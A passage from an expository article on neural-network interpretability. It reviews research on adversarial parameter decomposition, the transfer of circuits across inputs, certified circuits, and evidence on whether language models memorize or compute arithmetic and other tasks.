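| All three | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Each component computes 2x on its own, but the two together compute 4x, and a catalogue with one component for each of n inputs would compute 2nx when all of them are combined. A decomposition with one shared weight of 2 passes the test because S₁ and S₂ are the same set, so combining them still gives 2x.

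The catalogue fails because its entries duplicate the same weight, but a catalogue whose entries occupy separate weights can pass. For example, suppose the network f(x, y) = 7x + 4y only ever receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it stores the answers 7 and 4. One component can hold the 7 and another the 4, and combining the components preserves both answers. The test therefore rejects a catalogue that the explainer invented but accepts one that describes separate stores in the network.

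Bushnaq and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that on any input we can remove the unneeded components, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. Suppose the network that computes 2x also had one component that adds 3 and another that subtracts 3. Removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it, so both count as necessary under this rule. The two-input test is a special case, in which we remove every component that x₁ doesn't need and then restore those that x₂ needs.

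### Adversarial parameter decomposition

No one can try every combination of removals in a large network, so Bushnaq and colleagues train a decomposition to withstand the worst ones they can find. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices plus a remainder. A rank-one matrix has one read direction and one write direction. It measures how much of the read direction its input contains and writes a proportional amount along the write direction. A matrix may have more of these components than it has rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms in superposition.
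2. Train a second network to estimate each component's causal importance at each position in a text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The remainder always counts as removable.
3. Weaken the components to the extent that their importance allows. A component with importance g keeps a share g + (1 − g)r of its strength, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the component stays whole, and if g is 0, its share can take any value.
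4. Choose the values of r in two ways: at random, and with an optimizer that searches for the values that change the output most.
5. Adjust the components and the importance estimates so that the output changes as little as possible in both cases. Penalties keep down the total importance, the size of the remainder and the frequency with which each component is needed.

Most of these ideas come from two earlier methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition and its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition. Researchers applied them mainly to toy models. The stochastic version tested whether components could be removed by trying only random values of r, which can easily miss the few combinations that seriously damage the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial step, an optimizer could find removals that made the output worse than random.

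The frequency penalty is also new. A rank-one component can contain two unrelated mechanisms that never operate on the same input. If the component is needed at 1,000 positions in a text, splitting it into two that are each needed at 500 leaves the total importance at 1,000, so there is no reason to split. The new penalty for a component needed at n positions is roughly n log₂(1 + n), so splitting lowers the total penalty from about 9,970 to about 8,970.

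This penalty alone would favour a catalogue, since 1,000 components, each needed at one position, would have a total penalty of only 1,000. The removals stop the splitting before it gets that far, because duplicate entries interfere with one another when several are present.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to their 67-million-parameter model, whose average next-token prediction loss was 2.71. Randomly removing unneeded components raised the loss to 2.84. Keeping only the components with some causal importance raised it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore captures much of the model's behaviour but misses some of what the model learned later in training.

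Bushnaq and colleagues compared the components with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, the components raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under three ways of counting parts. But the components had been trained on the model's final output, and the transcoders on the output of each layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, the components no longer did better. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for the components.

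The same transcoders did badly when the conditions changed. When several layers are replaced, each transcoder can take its input either from the original model or from the altered one, which includes the errors of earlier transcoders. Transcoders trained on original inputs raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when they received original inputs, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received altered ones. Those trained on altered inputs also did much worse on original ones. The components raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. A transcoder can learn to compensate for a particular pattern of errors and then do badly when that pattern changes.

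The components also did better than transcoders on feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all their features, whether the dictionary held 4,000 or 32,000.

A second check was how many features or components had more than one close match in a larger version of the same decomposition. The figure was 57% for features in a small per-layer transcoder and only 2.7% for components. These percentages are weaker evidence than the steady count, because components from different runs resemble each other less to begin with, and if most components have no close match, few can have two. Between runs with different random seeds, a component's write direction had an average similarity of 0.48 to its closest match, compared with 0.81 for features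 of ordinary per-layer transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this inconsistency matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. Six components in the third layer's MLP respond to the first character of emoticons such as `:)`. They changed the write direction of one of these components to favour the letter o, so that the model would complete emoticons as a surprised face, `:o`. The edit worked, but it had side effects on other text.

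Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the hand edit on the text around emoticons but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA had smaller side effects in both places. They say they cherry-picked the task because the model has components that deal almost exclusively with emoticons. The edit is good evidence that this one component does what its description says, but it doesn't show that such descriptions are generally accurate enough for editing.

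### Six components or 150

In a case study by Bushnaq and colleagues, an explanation carried over to a new sentence but failed when combined with other components. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the fewest components that preserve this prediction, and six were enough without adversarial removals. These form two readable paths, one that carries the information that a princess is female and one that detects a verb often followed by a pronoun.

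The same six components also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so they appear to pass the test of prediction on a new input. But they give "her" a probability of 0.895 after "The princess lost", well above the model's own figure, which suggests that something is missing. When an optimizer chose how much of the other components to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005.

The six components promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that promote other words. A search that included adversarial removals found a circuit of 150 components, which still gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under attack. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand all 150. They suspect that many published circuits have the same defect as the six-component one, because most circuit-finding methods test only one way of removing the rest of the model.

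### How much robustness to demand

The full decomposition withstands only a limited attack. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimizer to search for harmful removals of supposedly unneeded components. They measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means no change.

| Optimization steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
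| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the altered model gives the original's likely next words a little under half their original probability, on a geometric average. A model guessing evenly among all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the predictions are far worse than guessing evenly.

But complete robustness may be the wrong goal. When a network stores many mechanisms in superposition, the inactive ones each add a little noise, which largely cancels out. An unrestricted optimizer could remove all the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, which would change the output even if the decomposition were correct. Worst-case assumptions about noise cause the same difficulty for compact proofs.

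Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimizer use the same removals on a whole batch of texts, so it can't tune them to the noise in one text. They suggest basing the standard on removals that someone might actually want to make. For example, to erase a model's knowledge of biology, we might remove components needed only for biology texts, and the model should then behave as before on everything else. Such a removal is unlikely to match the noise in another text, and would do limited harm if it did.

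This standard is sensible, but it doesn't account for the results in the table, because the removals there were already shared across batches of 128 texts. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable, but they don't know whether the present decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into a general one. One of their proposals is to direct the attack at combinations of components that other texts in the batch need, which would make it more like the original test with S₁ and S₂.

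### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Researchers usually look for a circuit using a set of inputs rather than a single one, so the corresponding question is whether a circuit found on one set works on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The copying rule is always the same, but each prompt draws its words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control set that mixes the bands.

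They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found three circuits per model for each of the five conditions, 75 in all. Their method, ACDC, cuts connections between attention heads and MLP layers one at a time and leaves out of the circuit those that hardly affect the output. A cut connection carries the value it would have on a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones.

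Although the circuits looked specialized, most of the variation between them came from repeating the extraction with fresh prompts. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from different bands had on average 37% of their combined connections in common, and two circuits from the same band had 39%.

To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that all five conditions shared and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the same band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the average gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest.

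Interchange interventions gave the same result. Copying an internal state from a prompt with rare words into one with common words, or the reverse, had the predicted effect at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the misleading differences between circuits "phantom specialization".

Whole circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92% of prompts from the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands were right on only 72% of prompts from the rarer ones. The circuits for rare words were larger and tended to include the connections in the others, which probably accounts for much of the difference. In a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, the added connections again helped other bands nearly as much as their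 own, but the asymmetry in how whole circuits transferred reversed in four of the five models.

Tests of a circuit often keep every outgoing connection of any head or layer that appears in it, including connections that the method left out. In the largest model, this raised the measured accuracy of the connections shared by all five conditions by 0.85. A transfer test on circuits inflated in this way provides little evidence about the circuits themselves.

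Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their methods could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token selects the rule. Under one rule, the model copies a word from the prompt; under the other, it ignores the prompt and answers from a memorized table. In six models, removing attention heads impaired only copying, and removing MLPs impaired only recall from the table. Circuits for one rule had an accuracy of 0.999 on new sets of prompts for the same rule but about 0.58 on the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 0.5.

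### Variants of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found much less transfer between variants of a single task. They changed the structure, complexity or subject matter of the prompts for four tasks: choosing the right name, recalling which object is in which box, adding numbers and continuing a repeated sequence. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three language models.

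| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

So complete failure was rare, and transfer usually went in only one direction. Rai and colleagues score a circuit by how much of the right answer's lead over a wrong answer it preserves. In the Qwen model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two different mechanisms partly overlap.

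The two studies differ in several ways besides their results:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common the words are | Structure, complexity or subject matter |
| Models | Pythia, up to 1.4 billion parameters | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| How they find circuits | Cutting connections one at a time | Keeping the 5% with the largest estimated effects |
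| What they score | Mainly the share of right answers | The right answer's lead |
| Allowance for chance | Three extractions per condition | Resampling of the test prompts |

The findings are compatible. Replacing common words with rare ones is unlikely to make a model use a different procedure, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first may well. On the kind of task that both studies include, copying from a repeated sequence, their results agree, since all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions. Rai and colleagues' score is also stricter, because a circuit can lose much of the right answer's lead and still get the answer right.

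The difference in the last row leaves some doubt about the 136 pairs. Resampling the test prompts measures how much a circuit's score varies, but not how much the circuit would change if it were extracted again, so some apparent failures could come from the extraction. Circuits that failed both ways had a low median overlap of 45%, but this does little to resolve the doubt, because circuits from different frequency bands in the largest Pythia model overlapped even less and still mostly worked on one another's inputs.

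### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit that works on two sets of inputs may contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from an equal mixture of addition and box prompts in the Llama model. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition.

The mixed circuit was mostly a union of the other two. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for boxes, and 2% in neither. Two correct explanations should work side by side like this. But an explanation made up of many separate mechanisms can also pass the combination test, because passing shows only that the parts don't interfere.

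To separate such mechanisms, Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by which connections seemed to matter for each one, then extracted a circuit from each group. The grouping cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs without transfer in either direction, and in four of these the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The method can therefore suggest where a model might change its procedure, but it can't yet confirm that it does.

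### Circuits that survive changes to the data

If circuits vary from one extraction to the next, an obvious remedy is to keep only the parts that recur. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a guarantee. Their procedure works with any method that extracts a circuit from a set of examples:

1. Make many random subsets of the examples by deleting each example with probability p.
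2. Extract a circuit from each subset.
3. For each neuron or connection, count how often it appears.
4. Include it if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision.

With high confidence, a decision to include or exclude a part then holds for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

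r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For instance, if p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, then r = 5. Each subset keeps about a tenth of the examples, so the chance that it contains none of five changed examples is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The changes can therefore affect at most the other 41% of subsets. A part that appeared in over 95% of the circuits must still appear in over 54% of them, a majority.

This guards against one kind of catalogue. If a neuron enters the circuit only when one particular photograph is among the examples, it appears in about 10% of the extractions and can't get into the certified circuit. Neurons that respond to a misleading cue shared by most of the photographs can still get in, because the guarantee covers how stable the choice of parts is, not whether those parts explain the network.

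Anani and colleagues extracted circuits from image models using ordinary images, then tested them on four collections of unusual or altered images. Certified circuits had up to 56% higher accuracy than uncertified ones and up to 41% fewer neurons. In one circuit for recognizing African crocodiles, certification kept a neuron that responds to teeth and left out one that responds to birds. On language tasks with GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections with the same or better accuracy. These are the largest gains, and the theorem doesn't imply them, since a new kind of image is a much bigger change than five replaced examples. Still, they suggest that the unstable parts of a circuit are often the ones that fail to carry over.

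Requiring too much stability can also remove parts that the network needs. Suppose three routes through a network do the same job and each extraction picks one of them at random. Each route then appears in only a third of the circuits, so a strict threshold for agreement between circuits leaves out all three. Something similar seems to have happened in the largest Pythia model. The connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuit's accuracy, while those common to at least three recovered nearly all of it.

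### Reading a failed transfer

A circuit or other explanation may fail on a second set of inputs for at least three reasons, and each requires a different check.

| Reason | What to expect |
|---|---|
| The explanation is a catalogue | It works on the inputs used to build it but fails on fresh inputs of the same kind |
| The network has several mechanisms | Explanations transfer within each kind of input, and removing certain parts harms one kind only |
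| The method is unstable | Repeating the extraction on the same inputs gives explanations that differ in how well they transfer |

The first check is therefore to repeat the extraction and test each result on new inputs of the original kind. If the explanations pass this test but fail on another kind of input, the most likely reason is that the network uses several mechanisms. Removing parts of the network can then provide independent evidence, as it did for the copying rule and the memorized table. When explanations transfer in only one direction, comparing circuits of equal size also helps, because a larger circuit may do better simply by including more of the network.

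Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because a circuit identifies which heads and layers take part, and a single layer can hold an entire table. In the experiment with two rules, circuits for the memorized table carried over to new sets of prompts almost perfectly. They were also smaller than the circuits for copying, with 29 to 47 connections compared with 73 to 91.

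## Deciding whether the network itself memorizes

An explanation that is a long list of cases may be a bad description of an algorithm or a good description of a network that stores cases. We can't tell which from the network's correct answers, because a stored answer looks the same as a computed one. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) make this point about factual questions in *SoK*, a survey of memorization in language models, and add that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorizing and generalizing.

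A counterfactual definition removes some of the vagueness. A network has memorized an item if it handles the item well only when the item was in its training data. Checking this directly means retraining the network without the item, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. A test that needs less compute is to train the network on some items that no rule could predict, such as sums with random wrong answers. If the network reproduces those answers, it must have stored them.

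### Wrong sums planted among right ones

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, did this with addition modulo 97. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half of the 9,409 pairs, and gave 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, a random answer. Without any measures against overfitting, the network learned both the rule and the exceptions. It reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the unseen pairs and the training pairs, where it reproduced the random answers it had been given.

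The right explanation of this network is therefore a rule plus a catalogue of exceptions. Specifying the pair and the answer for each exception, as before, takes about 32,600 bits in total, compared with 62,100 for a table of all 9,409 answers. The rule alone would predict every unseen pair correctly, so a test on held-out pairs would never reveal the catalogue.

Doshi and colleagues could tell the two parts of the network apart because they knew what the algorithm looks like in the weights. A neuron that takes part in it has weights that rise and fall regularly as the input number increases, like a wave with a single frequency. They broke each neuron's weights into waves and measured how concentrated the result was, using the inverse participation ratio:

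IPR = Σ|xₖ|⁴ / (Σ|xₖ|²)²

Here xₖ is the strength of the wave with frequency k. The ratio is 1 if all the strength is at one frequency, and 1/97, or about 0.01, if it is spread evenly over 97 frequencies. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high ratios and one with low ratios.

They then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic neurons, the network gradually stopped giving the planted wrong answers but stayed accurate on the correct training pairs and the unseen pairs. When they started with the most periodic neurons, it lost accuracy on the unseen pairs but kept giving the planted wrong answers. Either result alone could mean that one skill is more fragile than the other, but together they are strong evidence for two separate mechanisms.

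Weight decay had a similar effect to removing the memorizing neurons. With enough of it, the network gave the true sums even for pairs whose training answers were wrong, so its accuracy settled at about 65% on the training set but was 100% on unseen pairs. Hardly any memorizing neurons remained. Batch normalization, which rescales the neurons' outputs during training, also suppressed the wrong answers, but it left the memorizing neurons in place and reduced their output. So when we find stored cases in the weights, we also have to check that they affect what the network does.

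The experiment depends on knowing the algorithm beforehand, since the ratio measures resemblance to a known solution. Nobody has such a solution for most of what a language model does, and even for addition, researchers have disagreed about what to look for.

### Thousands of narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B solve bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. By the paper's measure, this circuit preserved 96% of the model's performance, and about 200 neurons in each of those MLP layers were enough for most of that performance.

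Most of these neurons followed a recognizable rule. One fired for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular last digits or to two equal operands. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or a memorized table.

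A few overlapping rules can single out an answer. If one rule limits the answer to between 150 and 180 and another requires a last digit of 8, only 158, 168 and 178 remain. A third rule limiting it to between 140 and 165 would leave only 158. The 3,200 neurons are also far too few for each problem to have its own, since there are about 500,000 additions whose operands and result lie between 0 and 1,000.

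Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The partial loss is consistent with several rules supporting each answer.

The model's mistakes give some evidence against a plain lookup table. If Llama 3 8B failed because its table had gaps, the problems it got wrong should have fewer applicable rules. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more neurons whose rules applied, on average, but those neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was weaker. Both the difference in strength and the sample were small, but the result suggests that the model adds up many contributions to reach an answer rather than finding a single entry.

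### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They say each model places a number on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and along a straight line. They call this shape a generalized helix. The model then combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as the Clock network adds angles.

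To test the representation in GPT-J, researchers replaced the model's internal state for the number a with the nearest point on the fitted helix and measured how much this restored the right answer's score. The real state raised the score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so it is unlikely that the original helix fits only because it is flexible.

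The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks: whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. So GPT-J seems to hold information about numbers that the helix leaves out, and the evidence for rotation is strongest for addition and subtraction.

In a third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers along two paths. One path estimates the rough size of the sum. The other finds its last digit with features that resemble entries in an addition table, such as a "6 + 9" feature. If the first path narrows the sum of 36 + 59 to ten consecutive numbers, only one of them, 95, ends in 5. The model does roughly look up the sums of single digits, but it also uses this small table to add larger numbers, as people do with times tables in school multiplication.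 Someone who saw only the last-digit features would miss this and think that the model looks up all its sums.

### The same mechanism at two levels of detail

These accounts are less opposed than their titles suggest. Suppose a neuron receives the sum s through a circle with period 10 and computes

ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9)

If the sum s ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron fires. If s ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81 and the neuron does not fire. Examined by itself, the neuron follows the rule "the answer ends in 5". With a period of 100, 65 in place of 5, and a threshold of 0.6, the neuron fires for sums from 51 to 79 and from 151 to 179, which looks like a rule about ranges. A collection of such neurons could be described as either a bag of heuristics or a set of circles. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported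 a similar division, in which slow waves approximate the size of the answer and fast waves determine properties such as whether it is even.

The two descriptions sometimes make different predictions, though. A circle with period 100 gives a reason to expect a response at 51 to 79, but a strict rule for 150 to 180 does not.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* provides the best evidence so far that the neurons and the circles are parts of the same mechanism. It identifies 28 neurons that write to the circles, about 0.2% of the MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. They divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the remaining neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%.

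Each neuron has a narrow pattern. One responds when the first number is a multiple of 5 and the second leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, a pattern that could easily go into a list of heuristics. But each neuron also pushes in a particular direction on its circle, and the pushes within a group add up to an arrow that points to the right answer. For 6 + 8, the arrow points to 0 on the circle with period 2 and to 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. The larger circles distinguish 14 from 4 and 24.

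The model uses the same neurons for dates and times. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, although it could in principle have used a circle of 12 months. When the researchers copied the internal state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, an error we would expect if the circles determine the last two digits but nothing determines the hundreds digit.

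Reuse alone would not prove that the model has an algorithm, because a model that turned August into 8 could then look up 8 + 6 in a table. The small number of neurons is better evidence, since 28 of them account for most of one layer's contribution on 10,000 problems. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This also favours the circles, because there would be no reason to expect that pattern from deleting entries in a table.

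This account may be incomplete. The researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than normal to change the model's answers by moving its state around them. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work took place, therefore calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The 28 neurons also do worse when both numbers are large, probably because the selection missed some neurons with long periods.

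For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, the heuristics and the rotations are probably one mechanism described at two levels of detail. The same may not be true of multiplication and division. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operator were unique to that operator, and the helix fit some of these tasks poorly. A set of separate rules may still be the better description of multiplication and division.

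Other models may also add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that the representation they learn depends on how the text is cut into tokens. If an answer takes several tokens of up to three digits, the model has to compute each one modulo 1,000, and circles emerge. If every answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and the representation depends on the training method. All the pretrained models discussed here date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how well current models calculate or what method they use.

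### A payment model that looks up one field and ranks another

A single network can store values for one part of its input and apply a rule to another. *VRLLM* (Dou, Jain et al., 2026) describes a case from Visa Research, which fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B on billions of payment records. The model reads a record as text and estimates the probability that it belongs to an undisclosed rare class. To find out what the model had learned about a field, the researchers changed only that field and compared its estimates before and after.

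| Field and change | Share of positives in training | Estimate for true negatives | Estimate for true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product code Π to N | 0.24% to 33% | 0.036 to 0.240 | 0.412 to 0.837 |
| Product code N to Υ | 33% to 0% | 0.167 to 0.012 | 0.753 to 0.191 |
| Amount, lowest range to highest | 32% to 32% | 0.157 to 0.606 | 0.764 to 0.863 |
| Amount, highest range to lowest | 32% to 32% | 0.170 to 0.126 | 0.674 to 0.533 |

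The product codes have no natural order, and the estimates followed each code's record in the training data. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model stores a value for each code. For this field, the correct explanation lists the codes one by one. But the list is a catalogue of codes rather than transactions, because each value applies to any new record with the same code.

The amount ranges all had similar shares of positives in training, so memorizing those shares would have produced similar estimates for every range. The model instead gave higher estimates for higher amounts, which suggests a rule based on the order of the amounts.

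Dou and colleagues warn that a swap can create records unlike any real one. In their results, unaltered negative records in the highest amount range got an average estimate of 0.170, but records moved there from the lowest range got 0.606. The model may be reacting partly to the mismatch between a large amount and other fields that suit a small one. This objection applies less to the product codes, because negative records moved to code N got 0.240, fairly close to the 0.167 for those that had it originally.

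They also tested the model on merchants absent from its training data. The area under the precision-recall curve fell to 86.7% of its value for familiar merchants. But a comparison group of familiar merchants from the same business categories also reached only 92.1% of that value. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from the kinds of merchant, and only the remaining five points or so from their being new. The model appears to have memorized something about individual merchants, but not to depend on it heavily.

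### Sorting weights by loss curvature

Swapping fields works when we already suspect where the stored values are. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to separate memorizing weights from shared ones throughout a network, without a list of memorized items.

Loss curvature measures how sharply a network's error bends upwards as we move its weights in a given direction. For a single memorized example, the curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change in the weights destroys the stored answer. But when we average over many examples, directions that serve only one example have lower curvature than directions that many examples share. For instance, a direction with a curvature of 1 on each of 1,000 inputs has an average of 1, while a direction with a curvature of 100 on one input and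 0 on the rest has an average of 0.1.

Merullo and colleagues split the weight matrices of selected MLP layers into components, estimated each component's average curvature with K-FAC, a standard approximation, and deleted the components with the lowest curvature. They first tried this on an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with random labels on 10% of the images so that it would have to memorize them.

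| | Before | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the planted wrong label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
| Gives the true label for the same images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

The second row is the most informative. Damage alone could make the network forget the wrong labels, but it would not make it give the right ones. The network's general ability to recognize objects must have been present all along, overridden by the memorized labels.

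In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, the same treatment cut exact recitation of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Recitation of famous historical quotations, which were not used to choose which layers to edit, fell to 16.1%. The editing also made the model worse at predicting the next token in ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

The edit affected other abilities to different degrees. The model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and only 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model repeated its original solution word for word until the final addition, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

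Merullo and colleagues say that the components deleted from OLMo-2 could have held either memorized arithmetic or precise structure for calculating. Average curvature measures how widely a network uses a direction, so a general procedure for a rare task would rank low. If only one text in 1,000 requires addition, an addition algorithm would rank about as low as a memorized passage. The groups of periodic neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are the kind of structure that might look like memorization by this measure.

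The method can also miss memorized facts. Facts that come up often, such as a country's largest city, mostly survived the deletion, while accuracy on rarer ones, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%. The model has to store both kinds, but it uses the common facts often enough that the method counts them as shared structure. Curvature is therefore good at finding rarely used weights, but we need other evidence to decide whether those weights hold separate cases or a procedure. One could check whether different sums depend on different deleted components, as they would if the answers were stored in a table, or whether all sums need the same ones.

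A related measure has similar limits on single items. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators and measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the input rather than the weights. Curvature on training images starts to differ from curvature on new images at about the point where a model starts to memorize. But an individual image's curvature did not reflect how often the model copied it. For individual images, the study uses the counterfactual definition and compares models trained with and without them.

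### What to do with a long list of cases

If an explanation of some behaviour is a long list of cases, the following checks can help to decide whether the list reflects how the network works or only how the explanation describes it.

1. **Compare mistakes.** Write down which errors a store of cases and a faulty procedure would each produce, then look at the network's own. Sums that are off by exactly 100, for example, point to a procedure.
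2. **Use inputs that the network can't have stored.** Invented names, new merchants or unusually long numbers will do. If the network still succeeds, it has something more general than the list. A failure is harder to interpret, because a procedure can also have a limited range.
3. **Remove parts.** If removing one supposed entry damages many other cases in a regular pattern, the entries are probably pieces of a common mechanism.
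4. **Fit a second kind of decomposition.** If neurons give a list, try directions, curves or weight components, since the list may be a product of the tool, as the two accounts of the MIT licence suggest.
5. **Plant some memories.** Train a copy of the network, or a smaller one of the same design, with a few random answers mixed in, and apply the same method of explanation. It should find separate entries for the planted items and not for items that follow the rule.

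A short account that passes these tests is good evidence that the list came from the explanation and not from the network. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the network memorizes, because researchers may lack the concepts to describe what it computes, as they did for the Pizza networks' MLP layer before Yip and colleagues recognized that it approximates an integral.

Planting memories is the only one of these checks where we know the right answer in advance, so if a method fails it, we have little reason to trust that method on anything else. Passing is less conclusive, because random labels are an extreme kind of memory. They conflict with everything else the network has learned, whereas a fact that appears in thousands of documents is consistent with the network's other knowledge and may share weights with it. A method can find every planted label and still miss such facts, as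 the survival of common facts in OLMo-2 suggests.
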